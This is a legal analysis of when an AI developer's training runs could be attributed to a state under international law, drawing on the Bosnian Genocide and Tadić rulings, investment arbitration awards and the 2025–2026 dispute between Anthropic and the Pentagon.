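In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2007, by which time the respondent was Serbia. This time a state's responsibility was directly in question, because the court had to decide whether the massacre was Serbia's act.

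The court first applied the test of complete dependence. Mačák reports that a body without official status counts as an organ under this test only if it is merely the state's instrument, which requires a particularly great degree of control. If the body meets the test, it falls under Article 4 and the court need not consider Article 8. The Bosnian Serb forces had received essential support from Belgrade, but their leaders had disagreed with it over strategy. The court concluded that the forces had kept some real independence and were not an organ of Serbia.

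The court then turned to Article 8, under which Bosnia had to prove that Serbia had given instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. The court found no such proof for Srebrenica, so the killings were not attributable to Serbia. But it held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide, which did not depend on attribution.

Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the court should look at control over the whole campaign rather than over each operation. The court refused, because the rules of attribution do not change with the kind of wrong unless a special rule clearly provides for it. A government that wanted a looser test for large AI projects would have the same difficulty, since the many separate decisions involved in training a model would not by themselves change the test.

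The court also rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict is international, which was the issue in *Tadić*. But a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the court thought overall control stretched the connection between a state and a group's acts too far.

The judgment also cleared up a disagreement about how many tests of control *Nicaragua* contains for people without official status. The ICTY had read the 1986 judgment as containing only one, with "dependence and control" and "effective control" as two descriptions of it. In 2007 the International Court treated complete dependence and effective control as separate tests. A body that depends completely on a state counts as its organ, so all its work is attributed to the state, whereas effective control attributes only the particular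 operation the state controlled.

### Which court has the better argument?

The best argument for overall control is that a strict test gives a state a reason to hide its role. The state can equip a force, help plan its campaign and leave the worst decisions to local commanders, then gain from their acts without being responsible for them. Even if the state did give orders, a foreign government is unlikely to obtain them.

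Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in *Tadić*, made this case in a 2007 reply to the International Court. Mačák notes that he called effective control very exacting and thought it raised serious problems of evidence. Cassese also relied on the wording of Article 8. Instructions and direction both involve telling people to do something in particular, while he considered control a looser idea that could require different degrees of involvement in different situations. On his reading, control would add little to the other two terms if it also required proof that the state was involved in each operation. He also objected that the International Court had not shown what state practice or earlier decisions supported its strict test.

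In 2001 the International Law Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned an individual's criminal responsibility and which rules of war applied, not the responsibility of a state. Mačák similarly argues that the tribunal was wrong to use the secondary rules of state responsibility to decide whether a conflict was international, because that is a matter for the primary rules of the law of war.

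The Commission's point shows that the tribunal did not need to decide what makes a state responsible, but not that its decision was wrong. The judges had anticipated the objection. They argued that both kinds of case begin by asking when a private person acts for a state, and that the answer should logically be the same in both. The International Court disagreed because classifying a war and holding a state responsible have different purposes. A state can be involved enough in a foreign war to make it international without being responsible for every crime its allies commit. This seems right, and it weakens the tribunal's claim that one test must serve both purposes.

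The wording of Article 8 is less decisive, because a soldier in an army that a foreign state controls is arguably under that state's control whenever he fights. But overall control is hard to reconcile with the commentary, which requires the state to have controlled the specific operation. The commentary does leave a little room for a looser test. It describes the necessary degree of control as "a matter for appreciation in each case", which some writers take to mean that a looser test may suit some contexts. Mačák calls the sentence tautological and finds little state practice to support a looser test for cyber operations.

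For now, a government that brings a claim of state responsibility should expect a court to require effective control. Overall control is easier to prove, but the International Court of Justice has considered and rejected it. Negotiators could still choose overall control for a treaty exemption.

### Whether a company is an "organised group"

A company has most of the features that the ICTY looked for in an organised group. It has a structure, a chain of command and internal rules, and its employees normally do what management decides. A state that controls the managers can therefore control a training run without instructing each engineer. The tribunal used a looser test for armies because a state can control them through their commanders in the same way, and this reasoning applies at least as well to a company.

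But the tribunal's examples were a military unit and armed bands of irregulars or rebels. Mačák points out that the tribunal confined the overall control test to organised armed groups and kept the stricter test for groups without a military structure. On a literal reading, an AI company falls under the stricter test, even if it is well organised.

The overall control test may also be a poor fit for companies in practice. A rebel army usually has one main purpose, which it shares with the state that backs it, while a company may have many customers and products. A ministry could closely supervise one of the company's projects and have no say in the others. If that supervision amounted to overall control of the company, its unrelated work would also count as the state's conduct. A court could avoid this result by treating only the project team as the controlled group, but that would bring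 the test closer to effective control of a particular operation.

If overall control did apply to companies, "planning and supervision" would need a new meaning. For model development, planning would probably mean helping decide which model to train, what abilities it should have, and how much computing power and data to use. Supervision would mean monitoring the work and having a say in whether to change or continue it. Officials on a project's steering committee who approved each stage would be doing both. The state would also have to support the company, for instance with money or chips.

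An ordinary regulator should not meet this test, because otherwise strict regulation would make a whole industry part of the state. A licensing authority may read reports on every large training run and have the power to stop an unsafe one, but it oversees all developers this way and does not choose their goals.

Effective control would have to cover the training run. Mačák adopts Stefan Talmon's description, under which the state must be able to control how an operation starts, how it is carried out and how it ends. A regulator with the power to halt training has some control over the end only. A ministry that orders the run, approves major changes and decides when it ends controls all three stages.

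The answer is less clear when the ministry helps plan the run but leaves the company to carry it out. Mačák lists planning and choosing targets among the things the state must be involved in. But the International Court held in *Nicaragua* that even decisive participation in both was not enough by itself. Helping to choose a model's size and purpose would probably not be enough either. The best evidence would show whether officials controlled the decision to continue once the run reached the cap.

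The outcome of the dispute imagined at the start could therefore depend on which threshold applies. The government's minority stake, purchases and board seat do not show complete dependence, since others own most of the shares and the company can sell elsewhere. They also do not show effective control of the training run. Under an overall control test, the purchases might count as support, and the board seat might count as participation in planning if the government's director had helped to decide what the company trained. If the director had only attended meetings and voted on the accounts, the government's involvement would probably not meet even this looser test.

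### The same dispute over hackers

Lawyers have already tried to apply these tests to hacking, another kind of technical work. States can attack foreign networks through private hackers, whose links to a government are often informal and easy to deny. In Mačák's example, a state gives a group of hackers malware it has developed and coordinates the choice of targets with them. He thinks this would probably meet the overall control test but not the effective control test.

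The effective control test also excludes many weaker relationships. The Russian government was reportedly a long-term patron of the Russian Business Network, a criminal hacking group, and China has reportedly funded and trained universities that allegedly took part in cyber attacks. Mačák concludes that neither relationship would meet the test, even if the reports are accurate.

Scott Shackelford and Richard Andres argue that this makes it far too easy for governments to hide their operations. Peter Margulies has proposed a test of "virtual control", under which a state that funded or otherwise supported a group would have to prove it was not responsible for the group's actions. This would address the problem of evidence, because the supporting state has better access to the facts than the victim.

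Mačák answers that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier, and that these could quickly make a conflict worse. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul attribute the survival of effective control to states' self-interest, since the test gives them a safe zone in which to sponsor operations without becoming responsible for them. That may explain why governments have been slow to change the rule, though it gives victims little reason to support it.

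Mačák concludes that effective control remains the law but may be too strict for some online cases. He thinks an intermediate test could develop. Until one does, he suggests relying on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures against harm by private actors.

The position had changed little by December 2025, when Chen and colleagues published their study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and its partners. They describe effective control as the majority view in case law and scholarship. For cyber operations, they cite official statements by the Netherlands (2019), Brazil and Norway (2021), and Ireland (2023). In support of the looser test, they cite Cassese and a 2025 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, but no government. Four states are a small sample, but their statements show no move towards the looser test.

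Chen and colleagues accept that overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states applied it and accepted it as law, but they think it is too early to conclude that this has happened. They also doubt that it would solve the problem, since many hacker groups are too loosely organised for the test, and some follow a state because they share its aims rather than because it commands them. An AI developer is organised enough for the test, so only the second difficulty would remain. A company might train a larger model because it agrees with the government's ambitions, without being under the government's control.

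Chen and colleagues' example of effective control involves a software company, which resembles an AI developer more than a rebel army does. A state secretly hires the company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure that the program reaches its intended targets. If a state did the same with a hidden flaw in an AI model, the operation would probably be attributable to the state, but the company's work on its other models would not be. Chen and colleagues also list what is not enough for attribution under Article 8, including political sympathy, encouragement, tolerance, and the provision of funds or tools. A government could therefore pay for a developer's chips and praise its results without the training becoming an act of the state.

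### The thresholds compared

The tests would require different evidence about a developer and lead to different results. The table includes overall control because of *Tadić*, although the International Court of Justice rejects that test for state responsibility and it may not apply to companies.

| Threshold | What it requires | What it attributes to the state | What evidence would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
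| Complete dependence | The developer is merely the state's instrument and has no real independence. | Everything the developer does in that capacity, including acts that exceed its instructions. | Records showing that the state decides what the developer does across all its work, and that the developer could not carry on without it. Serious disagreements with the state would be evidence against. |
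| Effective control | The state controls the specific operation, such as one training run, from start to finish. | Conduct that is an integral part of that operation, even if someone ignored a particular instruction. | Orders to start, change or continue the run, and messages showing that officials had authority over it at the time. |
| Overall control | The state supports an organised group and takes part in planning and supervising its operations. | The group's acts in general, even without instructions or against them. | Grants or supplies of chips, together with minutes of joint planning and official approvals as the work proceeded. |

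## How have tribunals treated companies that a state owns or hires?

International judges developed the control tests for armed groups, which are not businesses. Arbitrators have also had to decide whether the conduct of an oil company, a dairy, a canal authority and a property trust counted as a state's. None of their awards is about AI, but they are a closer guide to how the law would treat AI developers.

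### Why a state-owned company starts out as separate

Under paragraph 6 of the International Law Commission's commentary to Article 8, international law generally respects the line that national law draws between a company and its owners, unless the company is only a front for fraud or evasion. A claimant therefore starts against a presumption that a state-owned company's conduct is the company's own.

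It makes no difference to attribution that the state founded the company, even by a special law. The Commission gave the example of Iran's workers' councils, which featured in several claims by American companies after the 1979 revolution.

Evidence can overcome the presumption by showing either that the company was exercising public powers, in which case Article 5 applies, or that the state used its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result". A ministry could therefore own all of an AI company, appoint its directors and collect its profits without any training run becoming an act of the state. But if the ministry used its votes to make the company carry out a training run above the treaty's cap, that run would be the state's conduct.

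### Six drilling rigs and a dairy's dividends

The Commission illustrated both sides of this rule with two cases from revolutionary Iran. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *SEDCO, Inc. v. National Iranian Oil Company* (1987), SEDCO, an American drilling company, complained that the state-owned oil company, NIOC, had kept six rigs belonging to SEDCO's subsidiary. The subsidiary's foreign staff had left Iran by the end of 1978. After the drilling contract ended, the subsidiary asked in writing three times to take the rigs home.

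NIOC replied that a sister company of the subsidiary, by then under government control, had bought the rigs under an old purchase option. NIOC said the price was $5.5 million or less, although the option had set a basic price of about $32.6 million for nine rigs. It produced no record of payment and no message about the sale. The tribunal rejected this account and held that NIOC had appropriated the rigs no later than 2 August 1980.

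The International Law Commission cited *SEDCO* as a case in which there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The award doesn't quite support that. The arbitrators noted, as evidence to the contrary, that the government had announced it would nationalise drilling and that NIOC had a major role in carrying out government policy. They found it unnecessary to decide whether Iran itself had taken the rigs, because the agreement that created the tribunal allowed claims directly against entities the government controlled. NIOC could therefore be made to pay in its own name, and it would owe the full value of the rigs whether it had acted for the state or as a private business.

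*SEDCO* is weak authority for the presumption of separateness because the question remained open. But it shows that a state-owned company can be liable for a seizure without a finding that the state carried it out.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal went further in *Foremost Tehran, Inc. v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (1986). The American Foremost group owned 31% of Pak Dairy, an Iranian company it had helped to found in 1959. Government bodies owned 30% in 1976. After Iran nationalised its banks and insurers in June 1979, government bodies controlled about 52% by the end of that year. They held 41% directly. Another 11% was in the names of farmers and workers, but a state body, the Financial Organisation, had lent them the purchase money and kept the right to vote their shares.

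By November 1980 government bodies also filled six of the seven seats on the board. The tribunal found that the shares and the board seats together made Pak Dairy a controlled entity, so Foremost could claim against it. But it treated the government's alleged expropriation of Foremost's shares as a separate question, which it answered by examining what the directors had done.

According to the minutes of a board meeting in March 1980, the Financial Organisation's representatives wanted Pak Dairy to pay the lowest dividend possible because it had foreign shareholders. The minutes also recorded that payments to foreigners were on hold because of the dispute between Iran and the United States. On 27 May the managing director telexed Foremost that, on the board's instructions, the company could not pay foreign shareholders "for any reason". Pak Dairy later called the telex unauthorised but had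 never specifically withdrawn it.

The tribunal held the government responsible for the withholding of the dividends. It did not find an expropriation, because in May 1980 Foremost still had its shares and two seats on the board. The tribunal awarded $1.4 million, according to *McKesson Corp., et al. v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2012), a later decision in the same dispute by the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court.

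An opinion filed with the award at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal explained this outcome by the fact that directors from government bodies and government-owned banks dominated the company. On that reading, a majority of the shares and board seats might almost be enough for attribution. The International Law Commission cited *Foremost* more narrowly, as a case of a state using its ownership to achieve a particular result.

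The narrower reading fits the reasoning better, since the tribunal singled out one decision and relied on minutes that recorded a political reason for it. But the tribunal didn't require a ministerial order, and treated the government's representatives on the board as enough to connect the state with the decision. In the imagined treaty dispute, the first government has a fifth of the shares and one director, who couldn't have carried such a vote alone.

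### Ownership as a presumption in *Maffezini*

Most later cases come from investment arbitration. A foreign investor claims that a state has broken a treaty promise, such as a promise to treat investors fairly, and a tribunal appointed for that one case decides. The investor has usually dealt with a public body or state-owned company rather than a ministry, so the government often replies that the dispute is with that body or company, not the state.

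*Maffezini v. Spain* (2000) was an early example. An Argentine investor had set up a chemicals business in Galicia with SODIGA, a regional development company. Public bodies owned about 88% of SODIGA. One of his complaints was that SODIGA had arranged the transfer of 30 million pesetas from his personal account to the business, as a loan he hadn't agreed to.

The tribunal used a structural test and a functional test. Under the structural test, it examined who owned and controlled SODIGA and why the state had created it. State ownership raised a presumption that SODIGA was a state entity, which Spain could rebut. Under the functional test, the tribunal examined what SODIGA was doing at the time. It treated SODIGA's advice on the project as commercial and did not hold Spain responsible for it. It considered the transfer part of SODIGA's public task of promoting industry, so Spain had to repay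 the money with interest.

A year after *Maffezini*, the Commission adopted the opposite presumption. Tribunals that follow the ILC Articles now generally presume that a company with separate legal personality is not a state organ, unless the claimant proves that it is completely dependent on the state. The functional test in *Maffezini* has held up better, because Article 5 also distinguishes a body's public acts from its commercial ones.

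SODIGA resembles a public development fund that invests in an AI company and sends people to help run it. Under *Maffezini*, the fund's size and public ownership would have mattered a lot. Today a claimant would need to show what the fund did to bring about the training run in dispute.

### Public bodies that acted like businesses

*Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008) shows that a public purpose may matter little. Two Belgian dredging companies had won a contract to widen and deepen part of the Suez Canal. They said that the Suez Canal Authority had misled them about the work during the tender. The authority was a public body with its own legal personality and the legal power to regulate shipping in the canal and collect tolls.

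The claimants tried all three main routes to attribution, but their claim failed. The tribunal held that the authority was not an organ of Egypt. The authority did have governmental powers, but it hadn't used them against the dredgers, because any business looking for a contractor could run a tender in the same way. The tribunal thought it irrelevant that maintaining the canal was the authority's central public duty. It also found no proof that Egypt had controlled the acts in dispute.

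This reasoning counts against the argument that AI training is governmental because it serves national security or economic strategy. A public computing agency might exist to serve those goals and still buy chips and hire engineers as a private company would.

In *Hamester v. Ghana* (2010), the investor, a German company, ran a cocoa-processing venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board, a public body. They disagreed over the price and supply of beans. Ghanaian law made the board a "corporate body" that could sue and be sued in its own name, and the tribunal concluded that it was not an organ of the state.

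To apply Article 5, the tribunal looked at each act separately. It treated the price of beans as a commercial matter because the board had negotiated it with its partner, though officially imposing a price might have been a use of public power. The board's alleged breaches of contract and its quarrels with a fellow shareholder were also commercial.

The claimant also relied on Article 8. The government had a policy that cocoa should be distributed fairly among processors, and officials had known about the dispute and discussed it with both sides. The tribunal did not find that any of this amounted to an instruction.

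Judging by *Almås v. Poland* (2016), a policy motive doesn't turn a commercial act into a governmental one. Poland's Agricultural Property Agency had ended two Norwegian investors' lease of farmland, and the investors argued that its real reasons were political. The tribunal, chaired by James Crawford, found that the agency had relied on a right under the lease that any landlord could have. It also found that the agency was not in fact a state organ, after considering whether it performed core government functions, took daily orders from central government or lacked all operational autonomy.

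### A government decision behind a commercial act

Article 8, by contrast, can attribute an ordinary commercial act to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it. *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009) is the best-known example and the most doubtful. Pakistan's National Highway Authority, a public corporation created by statute, hired a Turkish company to build a motorway. In 2001 the Authority ended the contract and expelled the company from the site.

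The tribunal rejected attribution under Article 4 because the authority was legally separate from the government, and under Article 5 because general public powers weren't enough to make this decision governmental. But it accepted attribution under Article 8, because General Pervez Musharraf, the country's military ruler, had expressly cleared the decision to terminate, and everything the company complained of followed directly from that decision.

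Although the conduct was Pakistan's, Bayindir's treaty claims failed because the tribunal found that the company's poor performance could reasonably justify its expulsion.

Clearance is a weak form of control, because the person asking for it has usually already decided what to do and the official giving it may know little about the details. The tribunal defended its approach by saying that tests developed for armed intervention don't always suit economic disputes. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice had refused to vary the attribution rules by type of wrong.

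The result is easier to defend on the facts of the case, because the man who gave the approval held most of the power in Pakistan. If tribunals applied the reasoning more widely, every licensed training run would count as an act of the state.

*EDF v. Romania* (2009) is a stronger example. EDF (Services) Limited had invested in shops at Bucharest's Otopeni airport through a joint venture. Its partners included the airport operator and the national airline, both owned and controlled by the Ministry of Transport. The contracts that the business depended on ended, and auctions for commercial space at the airport replaced them.

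Neither company was a state organ or had used governmental authority. But the tribunal attributed their conduct to Romania under Article 8 because the evidence showed that the ministry had used its position as owner to bring about this result, and had not merely approved a plan that the companies brought to it. As in *Bayindir*, the investor lost on the merits.

The *EDF* tribunal also looked at whether the state had pushed the companies to act against their own commercial interests. This is useful evidence, because a company that acts against its interests probably has a reason, but it shouldn't be a requirement. Under Article 8, it doesn't matter whether the company would have liked to do the same thing anyway, and it is often unclear beforehand which business decision is best.

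A government and an AI developer may both want a larger model. If a ministry orders a training run that the company also expects to be profitable, the order can still make the run the state's conduct, but a claimant would find it harder to show that the order was the reason for the run.

### Control of the votes without control of the decision

In *Tulip v. Turkey* (2014), the state controlled the company, but the investor couldn't connect that control to the disputed act. Emlak, a real-estate investment trust, had ended a contract for a large building project in Istanbul with a joint venture that involved a Dutch company. Turkey's public housing agency, TOKI, had majority voting control of Emlak.

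The investor argued under Article 5 that a zoning law favoured Emlak when it bought land or applied for construction permits. The tribunal thought the law made Emlak a privileged company but gave it no authority over anyone else. An AI developer with tax breaks or priority access to state computing power would be in much the same position.

Under Article 8, the tribunal accepted that TOKI could have used its control to pursue a state purpose, but found that TOKI had not directed, instructed or controlled Emlak's handling of this particular contract. The termination was therefore Emlak's own act, and the claim failed.

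Even complete ownership may not make a company's acts attributable to the state. In *Ortiz v. Algeria* (2020), the state owned 100% of a construction company, and a government body had authorised its joint venture with the Spanish investor. The tribunal was prepared to accept, with some reluctance, that Algeria had general control of the company. But it found no convincing evidence that the state had given instructions for any of the three acts in dispute, so Article 8 did not apply. On this reasoning, a government would not be responsible for all of an AI venture's later training runs just because it had approved the venture's creation.

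### What kind of evidence persuaded the arbitrators

A large shareholding helped a claimant show that the state could control a company, but it was usually not enough to show that the state had done so. The tribunals wanted evidence about a decision, such as the dairy's minutes and telex or the general's clearance of the termination.

The equivalent evidence for a training run would be a direct order from a ministry, or board minutes showing that government directors carried the vote and gave the government's reasons. Emails in which the company's managers objected and then gave way would also help. A shareholder register or a general cooperation agreement would prove much less.

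A minority share can matter too if it comes with special rights. A shareholders' agreement might let a government that owns 20% of a developer approve its budget or choose its chief executive, which could amount to general control. The claimant would still need to connect those rights to the particular run.

A company that the state only hires has weaker ties to the state than one it owns. In *Jan de Nul* and *Bayindir*, public bodies had hired foreign companies for work of national importance, and the companies sued the state as private investors. *Beijing Urban Construction v. Yemen* shows that a state-owned company can also sue a state as a private investor. Under Article 8, a state's purchase order to an AI developer would matter only if it amounted to an instruction to do the act that broke the treaty. An order for a model of a certain quality would leave the developer to decide how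 much computing power to use.

What a state's officials and courts say about a company outside the arbitration can also matter, especially when the claimant argues that the company is an organ in fact. In *Flemingo DutyFree v. Poland* (2016), the tribunal gave great weight to a senior official's statement that the state airports enterprise operated "within the structure of the Ministry". In *Deutsche Bank v. Sri Lanka* (2012), the tribunal found that the national petroleum company's acts could be attributed to Sri Lanka, and it relied on the country's Supreme Court having described the company as a government creation with only an aura of independence. A government that tells its parliament that a laboratory is part of a ministry may therefore have difficulty denying this before a tribunal.

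### Whether inconsistent awards can be a guide

These awards bind only the parties to each case. No higher court makes investment tribunals follow each other, and they have not always agreed. *Maffezini* presumed a company's link to the state from ownership, while later tribunals required claimants to prove that link. *Bayindir* accepted a looser link than *Tulip* or *Ortiz*.

Some tribunals were also vague about which attribution rule they applied. In *Nykomb v. Latvia* (2003), the arbitrators held Latvia responsible for a wholly state-owned electricity company that had no commercial freedom, but did not say which rule applied. The *Deutsche Bank* tribunal offered several grounds in the alternative. In *Ampal v. Egypt* (2017), the tribunal cited Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 together. This vagueness is a defect because the choice of article determines whether all of a company's official conduct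 counts as the state's or only particular acts.

The tribunals disagree less than a list of winners and losers would suggest. *EDF* and *Tulip* reached different conclusions because only the investor in *EDF* could connect the government with the act. Since 2001, most of these tribunals have also started from the same text, the ILC Articles. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counted 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles or their commentary. Tribunals may still apply the Articles differently, but using the same text makes their mistakes easier to identify.

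Tribunals applying the Articles agree that state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. They also generally require a link between the government and the particular act, unless the company is so dependent on the state that it counts as a state organ. A tribunal hearing an AI case could follow them on both points with some confidence. It should be more careful with *Bayindir*, where a ruler's permission was enough for attribution and the finding did not affect who won.

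## Would the conduct of American AI developers count as conduct of the United States?

On the public evidence, training runs by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not count as conduct of the United States. But all four companies have worked closely with the US military since 2025, and in 2026 the government tried to force one of them to change its terms. Some of their work for the military could count as the state's conduct.

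Suppose the United States had joined the imagined treaty and one of these companies trained a model above the cap. A member state that attributed the training run to the United States would have to connect US officials with it. It would probably look for evidence in the companies' defence contracts, the government's threats and the agreements made at the White House.

### Training, supply and use

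A company trains a model, the company or a partner supplies it to the armed forces, and the armed forces use it. Under the attribution tests, some of these acts may count as conduct of the United States while others do not.

Military use is the simplest case, because the armed forces are a state organ and whatever they do with a model is conduct of the United States, no matter who built it. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets. The bombardment would be American conduct even if no AI had been used. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't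 know.

Supplying a model to the government is normally the company's own conduct. The purchase is an act of the state, but the sale is commercial, like the other software sales that Maddocks discusses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, records as undisputed that Anthropic only provides its model, Claude, to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Once the model is in place, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts.

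A developer trains a model before the military uses it, and often trains it for many customers at once. A treaty cap on computing power would apply to training, so the military's later use of the model could not turn the earlier training run into an act of the state.

Versions of a model built for the government may need a separate answer. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. If officials had dictated how Anthropic trained those models, that training could be attributable to the United States even if the training of the commercial Claude was not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a looser arrangement, in which cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before the military uses it, and Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This is similar to what a careful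 customer would do with any important product.

### What the defence contracts require

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired all four companies to develop prototypes. The contracts were for two years and worth up to $200 million each (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*).

The Intercept later obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit, though the government had heavily redacted many of the documents. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include fighting, logistics, military intelligence and automated decision-making. They also agreed to forecast trends and risks, take part in simulated crises, comment on the Pentagon's plans for using AI and brief officials on how their models perform. Google was to report on how US adversaries use AI.

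Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told the outlet that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. That may be fair, but close cooperation is not enough for attribution. Much of the influence under these contracts also runs from the companies to the state, because the companies advise the Pentagon on its strategy.

Two of the terms relate more closely to training. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The contracts also envisage "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. The Pentagon therefore expected its needs to affect the models, but a developer told about a customer's needs still decides how to respond. The Intercept describes no term that lets officials order a training run, set its size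 or decide when it ends.

An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government employees and help them use the company's system, including at combatant commands. If an officer told one of these engineers to run the system during an operation, the officer's instructions would probably make that work attributable to the United States. Article 5 might cover it too, since Maddocks counts operating military equipment as a governmental function. Neither rule would apply to the OpenAI staff who train the company's next model.

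The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. That section could give the Pentagon some say over OpenAI's work, or it could deal with human supervision of the system in use. The second reading is at least plausible because of what is known about the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies. The German broadcaster DW reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on classified networks. One of the contractors said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

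In two other documents, which could matter more, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. A developer might have to train a model further to do this, so a binding term of this kind could have come close to an instruction about training. But the Pentagon and OpenAI both told The Intercept that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract included no such provision.

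### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over the use of Claude rather than its training. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and relied on the contract.

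According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all its contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

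Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal for classified networks that same day, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". OpenAI, too, claims to have kept some limits on what the military may do with its models. It told The Intercept that its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

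### How the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It won in California on 27 August. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on the military use of AI. She granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

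Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 25 September. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Two of the three judges held that the statute required no hostile intent. They also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy for AI safety. The third judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

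The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

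On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By early December, the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects it to do so because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

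### What an open refusal shows about control

The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic does not completely depend on the United States. A company that was merely the state's instrument would hardly bargain with it for three months, turn it down in public and then sue it. The International Court of Justice relied on much less when it found that the Bosnian Serb leaders had kept some independence from Belgrade. Anthropic also carried on without the Pentagon's approval, announcing a new model, Mythos, in April, about a month after the designation.

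The government still had considerable power over the company. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But as in *Nicaragua*, the power to apply pressure is not control, and here the pressure did not change the conduct in dispute.

The refusal is weaker evidence about training, because the dispute was over how the military could use a finished model. Officials could still have directed some other project, whatever Anthropic's position on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic had also agreed to most of the changes the Pentagon wanted. A tribunal would have to examine each project separately.

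Attribution would have been more plausible if Anthropic had given way. Mačák thinks direction usually involves a threat or an inducement, and Hegseth had made a specific threat with a deadline. If Anthropic had then supplied Claude without restrictions, a claimant would have had unusually good evidence that the company was acting under the state's direction. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been even better evidence, because the state would have been ordering one named company to do a particular job. In both cases the supply might have been attributable to the United States, but not the training, which would already have been complete. If the government had ordered Anthropic to train a new model without certain safeguards, that training could have been attributable as well.

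A smaller question is whether the United States directed Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the transition. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company wasn't helpful. That resembles direction. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic kept supplying Claude because of the threat.

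The government's statements also count against attributing the training to the United States. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, warned that the military would have to use "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. But the D.C. Circuit still relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

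These arguments concerned American procurement law and don't bind an international tribunal. But the arbitrators in *Flemingo* gave weight to an official's statement about a company's place in the state, and a tribunal could use Michael's memorandum in the same way. The Pentagon's complaint that it couldn't trust the result of Anthropic's training would need to be explained by any state claiming that the Pentagon was secretly running that training in early 2026.

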